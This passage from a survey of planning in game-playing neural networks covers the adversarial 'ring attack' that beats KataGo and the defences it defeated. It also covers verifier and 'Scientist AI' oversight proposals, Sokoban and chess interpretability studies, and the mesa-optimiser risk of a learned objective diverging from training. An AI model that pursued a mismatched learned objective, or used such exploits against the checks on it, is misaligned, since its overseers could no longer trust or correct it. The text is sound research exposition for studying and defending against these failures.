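Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players when it searched 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million positions would take over an hour per move on a good home computer. The difference between the last two rows could be chance, but KataGo clearly did better with more search.

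The adversary was a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it. Its training used about 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo's and taught it to exploit KataGo specifically. KataGo's self-play had apparently included too few ring attacks to correct the network's judgement.

### Why more search did not fix it

KataGo's search used the exact rules of Go, so the mistake came from its network rather than its model of the game. If a line of search ended before the capture, the search averaged in the network's mistaken estimate.

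Suppose the capture is 20 moves away and each player has three reasonable moves at every turn. That makes 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, lines of play. A search of 10 million positions can cover only a small part of them, so it relies on the network to choose which ones to follow. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search spends little effort on moves that might rescue it. More search helps because it sometimes reaches the capture anyway, but it may do so too late in the game to save the stones.

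People could read KataGo's whole search tree and still miss this weakness. Its code and networks had been public since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. By the standard in the opening section, this is strong evidence that KataGo is opaque.

People could easily understand the attack, however, once the adversary had found it. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, learned it from the game records and won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without computer help. He even won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start. Other players have since used ring attacks against several strong Go programs. The adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

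After the attack was discovered, researchers also found traces of the flaw inside the network, which are a useful lead. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by one stone, so that a ring was complete in one and open in the other. The activations were similar up to layer 25, but a few groups of them differed sharply in layer 26. Training KataGo to resist the attack changed the same groups in a similar way.

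### Defences that failed

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against a version of KataGo that searched only 32 positions per move.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, adding about half the computation used in its original training. It won 47 per cent of 400 games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 positions per move, and 17.5 per cent of 40 games at 100,000. It still won by capturing rings, but set them up slightly differently. KataGo had apparently learned to handle the versions of the attack in its training games without learning to judge rings in general. However, the new attack needed more computation for each gain in win rate, so Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind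 might eventually make beating KataGo require too much computation to be practical.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), by Tom Tseng, who had also worked on the original attack, and his colleagues, tested three defences: KataGo's own approach, repeated rounds in which the adversary and the defender trained against each other in turn, and replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, the type of network used in language models. Some defences stopped the attacks they were designed for, but newly trained adversaries beat all of them, mostly with other versions of the ring attack. KataGo's convolutional layers process the board in small areas, which had seemed a possible reason for its trouble with large rings. The transformer's failure suggests that this can't be the whole explanation.

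### Proposals for checkable world models

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes an AI system with three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions would affect the world, a safety specification sets out which effects are acceptable, and a verifier has to prove that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. People could then check the model, the specification and the proof without understanding the network that chooses the actions.

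In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals of its own in the world. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. It could estimate how likely another AI's planned action is to cause harm, and block the action if the risk is too high.

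But a learned model can be as opaque as a policy. MuZero's model is hard to read even with a decoder, and Jinke He and colleagues found it unreliable for play unlike the agent's own, where accuracy would matter most for a safety check. Dalrymple and colleagues partly accept this objection. They rank world models by how well people can check them, and put black-box simulators trained on data near the bottom. Their proposal therefore depends on building a very different kind of model from MuZero's, and nobody has done that for anything as complicated as the everyday world.

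KataGo illustrates a further difficulty. Its model of Go was exact and readable, but its judgement of positions was flawed. A verifier would have had to prove that no sequence of moves by an opponent could make KataGo lose a large ring of stones, and there are far too many sequences to check one by one. The rule about passing was much easier to guarantee, because it relied on a property of the board that a program can establish from the rules of Go, whatever the network predicts. That rule stopped the passing trick completely but gave no protection against the ring attack.

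## Planning inside a Sokoban player trained without a model (2019–2025)

Programmers wrote the searches in AlphaZero, MuZero and KataGo, so researchers knew that these systems planned without having to look inside them. A network trained by a model-free method may or may not plan, and if it does, it must have acquired the procedure through training. The best-studied example is a network that plays Sokoban, the puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets that Hamrick and colleagues had used to test MuZero.

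The player moves one square at a time and pushes a box by walking into it, but can't pull boxes. The level below has 16 squares surrounded by walls.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | player | | | |
| 2 | | box | | |
| 3 | | | wall | |
| 4 | | | | target |

Pushing the box left from B2 to A2 would lose this level. The player could not push it right again, because that would require standing inside the wall to its left. The box could only move up and down column A, which has no target. In larger levels, a careless push may not cause a problem until much later, for instance by sealing a corridor that another box needs. A player that always pushes the nearest box to the nearest target will often get stuck, so thinking ahead helps.

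### The DRC network

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) on Sokoban levels with four boxes. Its memory is a grid that matches the board, with a set of numbers for each square. Each update changes a square's numbers based on the current view of the board and the numbers stored for neighbouring squares. The main version, DRC(3,3), has three such layers and makes three passes through all of them, called *ticks*, before each move. The memory carries over from one move to the next.

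The network learned only from rewards. It received 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for putting a box on a target, and −1 for taking one off, with a small penalty for every step. It had no model of the game and no search, and its training did not include predicting the next position. The table compares its results on unseen levels with those of other systems.

| System | Solved after 20 million training steps | Solved after 1 billion |
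|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet, a deep convolutional network with no memory between moves | 14% | 96% |
| I2A, which simulates play in a learned model | 21% | 84% |
| A network with memory but no grid | 5% | 74% |
| VIN, a network built to imitate a planning algorithm | 12% | 56% |

I2A's developers had originally reported about 90 per cent, under somewhat different training conditions, which would still leave it behind DRC.

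Guez and colleagues also made a harder set of levels from ones that an earlier trained network had failed ten times. After training on that set, DRC(3,3) solved 91.5 per cent of its test levels, and a version with nine layers and one tick solved 94 per cent. On the hardest set, the nine-layer version solved 80 per cent of levels in under 48 minutes of testing. A tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94 per cent, but took 10 hours.

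In another test, Guez and colleagues held the player still for up to ten steps at the start of each level while the network kept running. The network received no new information, but it then solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels. A search also tends to improve when it has longer to run. The network also performed well on unfamiliar levels with seven boxes instead of four, where its performance fell by only 3.5 per cent.

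These results suggest that the network plans, but they don't prove it. Information spreads through the grid from neighbour to neighbour and takes time to cross the board, so even a network that doesn't plan might benefit from extra ticks. A large enough collection of rules of thumb might also work on new levels. Guez and colleagues chose to define planning by behaviour, partly because they doubted that a definition should exclude a network that imitated a planner almost perfectly.

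### Routes in the network's memory

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own DRC(3,3) and probed it for two facts about each square. The first was whether the player would step onto the square later in the game and, if so, from which side. The second was whether the player would push a box off the square and, if so, in which direction. Each probe read only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square.

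These probes did far better than probes on the raw board. Giving them the neighbouring squares as well helped little, so the network apparently stores information about what will happen on each square at that square's own position in the grid.

Bush and colleagues drew the probes' outputs as arrows on the board, which formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew over successive ticks, some forward from a box and others backward from a target, often several at once, until they met. When the researchers held the player still for five steps, or 15 ticks, the arrows predicted what it would later do with steadily increasing accuracy.

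The network also revised its routes. In one level, it first routed a box down a corridor to a nearby target, which would have sealed the corridor and cut the player off from another box and its target. The network replaced this route with a longer one within the first six ticks. In another level, it initially routed two boxes to the same target. One box could reach no other target, and the network rerouted the other box.

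To test whether these routes affected play, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long way to the same result, where the network normally took the short one. They then changed the numbers in the network's memory so that the probes read "never" along the short way and the desired direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the network finished the level by the long way.

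| Edit in the final layer | Using the probes' directions | Using random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Send the player the long way | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Push a box the long way | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits to box routes were less effective in the first layer, at 56.2 per cent. All these levels were hand-made to offer a clear alternative, which ordinary levels often lack.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on difficult standard levels. Their probe for box directions predicted pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. Editing a box's next direction had the intended effect 49 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 82.5 per cent when they tried every alternative direction and counted any success that didn't immediately get the box stuck. Edits to the player's own route rarely worked. When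 the editing stopped, the network usually went back to a better plan.

### Walking in circles

Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the player sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, mostly within the first five steps of a level. Each step lowers the score, but it also gives the network three more ticks of computation before it commits to a push.

When Taufeeque and colleagues held the player still for six steps at the start, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared. They also replaced individual circles with waits of the same length. In at least 60 per cent of levels, the player's next 30 steps were the same as they had been after circling. The probes showed plans improving faster during circles than at comparable moments in other games. Through training on rewards, the player had apparently learned to circle to gain time to compute, though some circles may have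 been accidents.

### How the network builds a route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) identifies where the network stores routes. DRC(3,3) stores 96 numbers for each square, 32 in each layer. A *channel* is one of these numbers taken across the whole board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and found that 59 record routes. They called these path channels. One, for example, is active at squares from which the player will push a box down. Some path channels hold moves due within about ten steps, and others hold later moves, so the network can store two different pushes for the same square that are due at different times.

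Erasing what the path channels had carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 58 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for the other 37 channels.

Sets of weights between neighbouring squares, which Taufeeque and colleagues call *plan extension kernels*, extend the routes. In the small level above, the box has two equally short routes: down then right, or right then down. Simplified to leave out marks that lead nowhere, the process goes as follows.

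1. The view of the board puts marks for "down" and "right" at B2, where the box is. It also puts "right" at C4 and "down" at D3, the squares from which one push would put a box on the target.
2. A push down from B2 takes the box to B3, so a forward kernel adds "down" at B3. A box moving right can reach C4 only from B4, so a backward kernel adds "right" at B4. On the other route, the same kernels add "right" at C2 and "down" at D2.
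3. Other kernels handle turns. They link "down" at B3 to "right" at B4, and "right" at C2 to "down" at D2. Both routes now run all the way from the box to the target. The target itself sends a negative signal that stops them from continuing past it.
4. At B2, "down" and "right" weaken each other until only the stronger one is left. Suppose that at every tick each value becomes 1.2 times itself minus 0.4 times the other. If "down" starts at 0.60 and "right" at 0.50, they become 0.52 and 0.36, then 0.48 and 0.22, and by the fourth tick "right" is below zero.
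5. The extension kernels pass this loss along the rest of the losing route, at C2, D2 and D3, and its marks fade.

| Stage | Squares marked "down" | Squares marked "right" |
|---|---|---|
| First marks | B2, D3 | B2, C4 |
| Both routes complete | B2, B3, D2, D3 | B2, C2, B4, C4 |
| One route left | B2, B3 | B4, C4 |

Other channels turn the box's route into moves for the player. They copy "down" from B2 to B1, where the player has to stand to push, and add the step from A1 to B1. The player then pushes down twice, walks through A3 to A4, and pushes right twice. After each push, the new view of the board cancels the mark the player just used.

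In a real level with two equal routes, the network settled on one by the end of its second step. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active, as this account predicts.

The same kernels let the network backtrack from a dead end. In one 20-by-20 level, the network was extending a route backward from the target when the route hit a wall. The wall produced a strong negative value, which spread back along the route and weakened it until an earlier turning became the stronger option. When the experimenters made the values at the wall positive, the network drew its route straight through it.

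They repeated this test on 512 levels, at places where part of a route had suddenly faded next to a negative value. Making that value positive kept the route from fading in 85 per cent of cases for channels that hold distant moves, but in only 49 per cent for channels that hold the next few moves. Negative values in the second group also serve other functions, such as choosing between routes.

This account meets a demanding test, because Taufeeque and colleagues could use it to repair one of the network's failures. The network trained only on 10 by 10 boards, and it failed on long zigzag levels of 16 by 16 or more, even with a substitute output stage that can handle bigger boards. The researchers saw that its routes faded as they grew longer. They multiplied the weights that maintain and update the routes by 1.2, without retraining, and the network solved zigzags of up to 25 by 25.

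The explanation is incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the channels. They also could not explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the route for no apparent reason.

### Other networks and another game

Taufeeque and colleagues found similar path channels and kernels in four more DRC networks that they trained from different random weights, so the mechanism is not peculiar to one training run. But all five networks share a design that suits Sokoban unusually well. The memory has a place for every square, and its connections link neighbouring squares, just as a push moves a box to a neighbouring square. The network with memory but no grid solved only 74 per cent of levels. A different design might learn something else, or might plan in a form that is much harder to interpret.

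Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet that plays Sokoban. The ResNet has no memory, so it has to form its plan afresh at every move. They report preliminary probing results for a DRC that plays Mini PacMan, the small maze game that Hamrick and colleagues also used. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found that a ResNet had a plan that affected its moves, but only one of their main findings about the DRC held for it. Bush and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet shown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

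### Does this count as planning?

Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by those plans when it acts. The second condition covers both predicting an action's results and preferring some results to others, so it helps to separate the two.

| Criterion | Evidence from DRC | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| It represents a course of future actions | probes predict pushes up to 50 steps ahead | yes |
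| It works out what those actions would lead to | kernels mark the square that a push leads to, and walls block impossible pushes | partly |
| It compares alternatives by their expected results | rival routes suppress each other, and dead ends fade | partly |
| The chosen course determines what it does | editing a route changes the player's moves | yes |

On the second criterion, nobody has shown that DRC does anything like computing the whole position after each move it considers, as a chess program does. Its kernels contain the part of the rules that determines where a pushed box will go, so Taufeeque and colleagues claim to have found only some components of a model. Those components seem to be enough for many levels, since most of the difficulty in Sokoban is in finding routes for the boxes.

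The third criterion is the most disputed. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that DRC does not search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value. They could not find a value for each plan in the network's memory, and the waiting time a level required did not match the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined to solve it. The 2025 paper did find rival routes side by side and a mechanism that chooses between them. It argues that a route's strength works somewhat like a value, because targets strengthen routes and obstacles weaken them.

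But the strength of a route doesn't reliably measure how good the route is. In one experiment, the network started with two partly drawn routes, of 13 and 7 squares, each two squares short of the target. It chose the longer one. When the longer route started three squares short instead, the network chose the shorter one. The choice works like a race, which the shorter route usually wins because routes grow by only a few squares per tick.

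It is fair to call this planning by Bush and colleagues' criteria. Before the player moves, the network builds routes out of predicted pushes, drops routes that fail, and acts on the one that remains. This is narrower than the searches in AlphaZero or MuZero because it compares routes for boxes instead of whole future positions, so a definition that requires the system to simulate complete positions would exclude it. Under either definition, the network learned part of a model through model-free training.

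### Learned optimisation

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) considered this kind of outcome in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, before anyone had looked inside DRC. They called a system an *optimiser* if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Training algorithms are optimisers because they search for network weights that score well. Hubinger and colleagues proposed that training could also produce a network that is itself an optimiser, which they named a *mesa-optimiser*.

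Something can perform well without being an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well because its designer searched for a design that would, but the cap itself doesn't search. Similarly, a network may score highly because training selected good habits, and the only way to tell whether it also searches is to examine its internal workings.

The distinction matters because a mesa-optimiser's objective may differ from the one its designers used in training. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. If the agent learned to look for red things, it would navigate skilfully to the wrong place in a maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red.

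Taufeeque and colleagues claim in the 2025 paper that DRC proves agents of this kind can exist. They identify its route-building as the internal search and the strength of its routes as the learned objective. This objective differs harmlessly from the training reward. The reward penalizes every step, but the strength of a route doesn't account for its length.

The evidence for an internal search is fairly good, with the reservations above about how the network compares routes. The evidence that the network explicitly represents an objective is weaker. Nobody has found a separate part of it that scores a finished plan, and its preference for short routes comes from how fast routes grow. A sceptic could say that the goal is built into the weights, much as a bottle cap's purpose is built into its shape. But when Bush and colleagues gave their network levels with no player, where no move could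 achieve anything, it still drew routes from boxes to targets. We would expect this from a procedure aimed at connecting the two, although in some of these levels the routes later vanished and nobody has explained why.

The results give much less support to the worry about mismatched objectives. DRC's objective, if it has one, concerns boxes on a grid and leads to almost the same play as its reward. The agents that ran past the coin in Langosco and colleagues' experiment pursued the wrong thing, but we can't tell from their behaviour whether they were searching internally or following a habit. The danger that Hubinger and colleagues describe requires both an internal search and a wrong objective in the same system.

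## Chess networks that play without search (2024–2025)

AlphaGo Zero's network, which was designed to work with search, lost about 2,130 Elo points when it played without it. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to play chess without search in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. The networks learned by imitating the evaluations of Stockfish, widely considered the strongest chess program.

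### Copying Stockfish's evaluations

Ruoss and colleagues extracted about 530 million different positions from 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess. Stockfish 16 then spent 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion training examples, each with a position, a move and Stockfish's estimate of how good the move was. A single copy of Stockfish would have needed about 24 years to evaluate all the moves.

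Stockfish gives its scores in hundredths of a pawn, which the researchers converted into a chance of winning:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × score))

A one-pawn advantage (a score of 100) becomes 59 per cent, and a five-pawn advantage 86 per cent. The network takes a position and a move as input and estimates this percentage. To play, it rates every legal move and picks the one with the highest estimate. A separate program lists the legal moves, but the network never receives the position a move would lead to. The largest network had 270 million weights in 16 layers.

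### Results against people and programs

On Lichess, the largest network earned a blitz (fast game) rating of 2,895 over 174 games against people, which is grandmaster level. Over 228 games played mainly against other programs, its rating was only 2,299. The two ratings may not be comparable, because most people on Lichess rarely play programs. People also tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on and sometimes avoid losing. Chess masters who reviewed the games also attributed the gap to the network's style of play. It often sacrificed pieces for an attack, which worked well against people, but it lost to programs mostly through single tactical blunders. In one game, it captured a pawn with its bishop and lost the bishop to a simple pawn move.

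Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament between programs and tested each one on 10,000 chess puzzles. A program got credit for a puzzle only if it found every move of the solution.

| Player | Search during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest transformer | no | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero's policy alone | no | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% |
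| Leela's policy alone | no | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela | 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, as used for the training data | yes | 2,711 | 99.8% |

"Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" (2024) describes a transformer trained on evaluations from the chess engine Stockfish 16. Without searching, the transformer solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero did with search, but it remained about 400 Elo points behind Stockfish. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method.

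Some of the network's failures came from information missing from its training data. Its input was only the current position, so it couldn't detect when a move would repeat an earlier position and allow a draw. It also had trouble finishing games it was winning. The training data scored every forced checkmate as a 100 per cent chance of winning, so the network didn't learn to prefer a mate in three to a mate in five. It could switch from one winning plan to another without completing either.

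The researchers added a fix for each problem. One fix let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves if all five scored above 99 per cent and Stockfish agreed. The player that earned these ratings therefore used some search, but only in positions that were already won.

Ruoss and colleagues tested a smaller network on Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares, and its rating against programs fell from 2,054 to 1,539. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes a similar limit in a transformer that learned to imitate moves. It followed the rules even in very unfamiliar positions, but only partly adapted its strategy to Fischer random and to Horde, a variant where one side has a mass of pawns. The loss was much smaller against players on Lichess, where it played Fischer random nearly as well as standard chess.

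### Why this is not model-free learning

Amortised planning does the computation for planning during training instead of during play. Stockfish took about 1.5 seconds to score all the moves in a position, while the largest network takes about 0.06 seconds. AlphaGo Zero repeated this kind of training as its search results improved, but Ruoss and colleagues did only one round, using scores from a version of Stockfish that stayed the same throughout.

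Their network was trained by *supervised learning*, in which a network learns to reproduce answers supplied to it, rather than by reinforcement learning. Every target came from Stockfish, which looks ahead using the exact rules of chess. The network played no games during training, received no rewards and was not given the results of the games in its data. Model-free learning would have required it to learn from the outcomes of its own moves, as the Sokoban player did.

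The result shows that a network can learn much of what a strong search produces, but not that a system can reach grandmaster level without any planning, because the planning took place before training. Ruoss and colleagues think a network trained this way is unlikely to play much better than the program it copies.

In a test with equal amounts of training data, networks that learned Stockfish's scores finished about 250 Elo points above one that learned only which move Stockfish preferred. Scores carry more information, because the preferred move alone doesn't show whether the alternatives were nearly as good or disastrous.

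### The Leela team's transformer

Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, trained a transformer with 243 million weights for Leela on 500 million games that an earlier Leela network had played against itself, searching 600 positions per move. This is also supervised learning from a search, although the earlier network had learned chess through self-play.

The design suits chess better than a standard transformer does. In many transformers, the attention heads give more weight to parts of the input that are close together. On a chessboard, a bishop may matter more to a distant square on its diagonal than to the square beside it. Monroe and Chalmers gave each of the 64 squares its own set of numbers and had the network learn how each pair of squares is related. Many of its attention heads came to follow the moves of a particular piece, such as a knight or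 a rook.

| Network and method | Elo | Puzzles solved | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela transformer, one pass | 2,347 | 93.5% | 12.8 billion |
| Leela transformer, rating each legal move | 2,385 | 97.6% | 256 billion |
| Largest transformer of Ruoss and colleagues | 2,299 | 93.5% | 427 billion |

(Ruoss and colleagues give their own network a slightly higher puzzle score, 95.4 per cent.)

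Monroe and Chalmers say that their Leela network matches the earlier one with 30 times less computation. Most of the saving comes from how the networks choose a move. The Leela network gives a probability for every move in one pass, while the earlier one needs a separate pass for each legal move, which Monroe and Chalmers count as 20 passes. The difference for a single pass is much smaller, with 12.8 billion operations for the Leela network and about 21 billion for the earlier one.

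In some positions, the network evaluated the game better than a very deep search did. In a game between Leela and Stockfish, Leela was losing but built a *fortress*, a defensive setup that the stronger side can't break. Stockfish still scored the game as clearly won after examining 11 billion positions, and its score stayed that way for more than 100 moves. The transformer gave the only drawing move a probability of 93 per cent and rated a draw as by far the most likely result. Monroe and Chalmers chose this example, so it doesn't show how often such cases occur. But search plausibly has this weakness, because none of the lines it can reach ends in a position that looks like a draw.

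Leela still uses search in competitions. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later version of the design added more than 100 Elo points to the full program and helped it beat Stockfish in major tournaments.

### Four ways to find a move

Suppose White can move a knight to the square g6, where a black pawn can capture it. If the pawn captures, White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. A network that finds the knight move in one pass could be doing any of four things.

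| Explanation | What the network would do |
|---|---|
| Memory | recall the answer from a position in its training data |
| Pattern recognition | notice features that often make such a sacrifice good, without working out what follows |
| Look-ahead along one line | represent the later rook move and use it to decide on the knight move |
| Search over several lines | follow different lines and choose between them by comparing their results |

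Memory can't explain most of the results, because only 1.3 per cent of the starting positions in Ruoss and colleagues' puzzles had appeared in the training data, and the network solved 95 per cent of the puzzles. Playing strength alone doesn't distinguish between the other three explanations. Ruoss and colleagues found that networks with 8 or more layers solved about 80 per cent of a set of puzzles, while networks with the same number of weights in 2 or 4 layers solved about half. The extra layers might have carried out more steps of a calculation or recognised more complicated patterns.

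### Activation patching

*Activation patching* replaces part of a network's internal activity with activity from another input, to test whether the network's output depends on that part. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used it on an earlier Leela transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights. They studied only the policy network, without search. Like the newer version, this network has a separate set of activations for each square at every layer.

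The knight sacrifice is their main example, and they tested it as follows:

1. They ran the network on the position and recorded the probability it gave to the knight move.
2. They made a small change on the square h6, after which the network no longer favoured the sacrifice, and saved its activations for this altered position.
3. They ran the original position again, but at one layer they replaced the activations for one square with the saved ones.
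4. They measured how much the probability of the knight move fell, and repeated the test for every square and layer.

In the early layers, the replacement had the most effect at h6, the only square that differed between the two positions. In the late layers, it had the most effect at g6, where the knight lands. This was expected, because the network reads a move's probability partly from the square it leads to. In the middle layers, however, it had the most effect at h4, where the rook would arrive on White's next turn. The network's choice of the knight move therefore depended on information stored at the square of a later move.

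Patching shows where the network stores information that its output depends on, but not what that information is. The altered position also has to be chosen carefully, because one that differed too much from the original would change many unrelated calculations as well. Jenner and colleagues looked for changes that affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected a much weaker network's, so that simple rules would miss the difference.

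### Three lines of evidence in Leela

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess and kept 22,500. They removed puzzles that Leela failed to solve and puzzles that the weak network could solve, because the latter might not require look-ahead. They also required the opponent's reply to be fairly obvious, so that there was one main line to look for. They counted each player's turn as one move, so the third move in a line is White's second if White starts.

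Patching gave similar results across the whole set of puzzles. The researchers measured its effect in log odds, log[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability of the correct move. At the tenth layer, patching the square of the third move reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50 per cent to 13 per cent. For comparison, they took the largest effect in each puzzle from patching any other square, except the altered square and the square of the first move. This averaged 0.55, enough to lower a probability from 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

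The second line of evidence comes from attention heads. One head, L12H12, often passes information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. Each head has 4,096 links, one for every ordered pair of squares. Cutting only the link from the third move's square to the first's reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, and generally had a much larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 links together.

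Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces. In the example, a rook head could carry the information that a rook on h4 would attack the king. The researchers took the heads for the piece that would make the third move and blocked the information they carried from that move's square. They used longer puzzles, so that something remained to work out after the third move. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of these puzzles. Blocking heads for other pieces had little effect. This is the best evidence that the network uses a future move's consequences as well as its location.

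Third, they trained a probe to predict the square of the third move, given the network's activations and the square of the first move. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on a network with random weights. The accuracy was high partly because every puzzle had one clear solution that Leela had already found.

The evidence is weaker outside puzzles with an immediate capture. In 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. In the other puzzles, most effects were smaller, and cutting the special link in L12H12 did less than cutting all the others. Jenner and colleagues note that they don't know how the look-ahead works in detail, tested for only one line of play, and chose unusually difficult positions. They do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every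 position.

### Longer lines and alternatives

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) probed the same network for moves further ahead. Probes could still find the square of the fifth move, though less accurately than that of the third. For the seventh, accuracy was low but better than on a random network. The seventh move is the player's fourth turn, counting the present one, and seems to be close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

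The results depended heavily on the kind of puzzle. The attention head L12H12 was most important when the opponent captured the piece moved on the first move and the next move went to a different square. In five-move puzzles, it could also carry information back from the fifth move, so the network seems to reuse the same mechanism at different distances. L12H12 mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, mattered more in longer lines that did not. When the first three moves all went to different squares, no single head had much effect.

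Patching the squares of the opponent's replies had no significant direct effect, although probes could find some information about them. This is odd if the network is looking ahead, because a line of play makes sense only if the opponent's replies are good. One possible reason is that Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles with obvious replies.

Cruz also studied 609 positions with two good first moves, to which the network gave roughly equal probabilities. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other. Cruz takes this as evidence that the network considers several lines. The result suggests that later moves from both lines affect the choice. But a network's move probabilities have to add up to 1, so making one of the two likely moves less probable makes the other more probable. Two separate pattern detectors, each supporting its own move, could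 therefore produce the same result without the network comparing where the lines lead.

It is therefore reasonably well established that Leela looks ahead along one line in difficult tactical positions, because the network represents a later move and depends on it to choose the present one. Researchers have not shown that it searches over several lines. Pattern recognition probably accounts for much of its play in other positions, and may be part of the look-ahead too. Cruz says that the experiments can't definitively separate true planning from sophisticated pattern matching, and nobody has traced Leela's procedure step by step as Taufeeque and colleagues did for the Sokoban player. The network that learned from Stockfish has a similar design and strength, so it may also look ahead, but these experiments did not test it.

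### Solutions that the network finds and then drops

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined puzzles that Leela gets wrong. They used a method called the *logit lens*, which takes a network's activity at one layer, skips the later layers, and reads off the move the network would choose at that point. Leela's strength increased unevenly with depth. Its rating was 1,082 after 11 of the 15 layers, 1,670 after 14, and 2,268 after all 15.

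Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 of what they call *forgotten puzzles*, in which an earlier layer favoured the correct move but the full network played another. Nearly the same selection rules gave them 23,601 solved puzzles. Almost half of the forgotten puzzles ended in checkmate.

In the forgotten puzzles, an earlier layer might have chosen the right move by luck, because the middle layers favour aggressive moves and 87 per cent of these puzzles involved a sacrifice. To check this, Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' three tests and found the same kind of look-ahead. A probe found the third move in up to 79 per cent of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90 per cent of solved ones. They also examined forgotten puzzles where patching showed look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first one layer before the end. Cutting the special link in L12H12 displaced the correct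 move from first place in 30 per cent of them. Look-ahead therefore contributed to many of the earlier layers' solutions, though luck may explain some of the others.

In 68 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the network's final choice was a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favoured safety, so they measured each layer's preference for features such as king safety:

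preference = Σ π(m) [ c(after m) − c(before m) ]

Here π(m) is the probability the layer gives move m, and c is the score for the feature. Suppose a sacrifice lowers the safety of the player's own king by 50 points and a quiet move raises it by 10. A layer that gives the sacrifice 80 per cent and the quiet move 20 per cent has a preference of −38. If the probabilities are reversed, the preference is −2. The later layers shifted towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

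To test whether this shift caused the errors, the researchers adjusted the activity one layer before the end so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. With the same adjustment, the network solved 519 more of Ruoss and colleagues' 10,000 puzzles but failed 129 it had solved before. Adjustments in random directions helped much less.

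With the adjustment, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the adjustment did more than restore lost answers. Puzzles reward sacrifices unusually often, so greater aggression alone should improve the network's results. The results support the idea that a preference for safety overrides the look-ahead, but this general benefit probably accounts for part of the 71.7 per cent.

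When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move an average of 93 per cent of its visits. Training on these positions would therefore have taught the network to play that move, so the training target was not at fault. A preference for safety presumably works well in most ordinary games and carries over to rare positions where it is wrong. Removing the last layer wouldn't solve the problem, because the network plays about 600 Elo points worse without it. With enough time to search, the full program finds most of the correct moves.

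### Predicting moves from a mechanism

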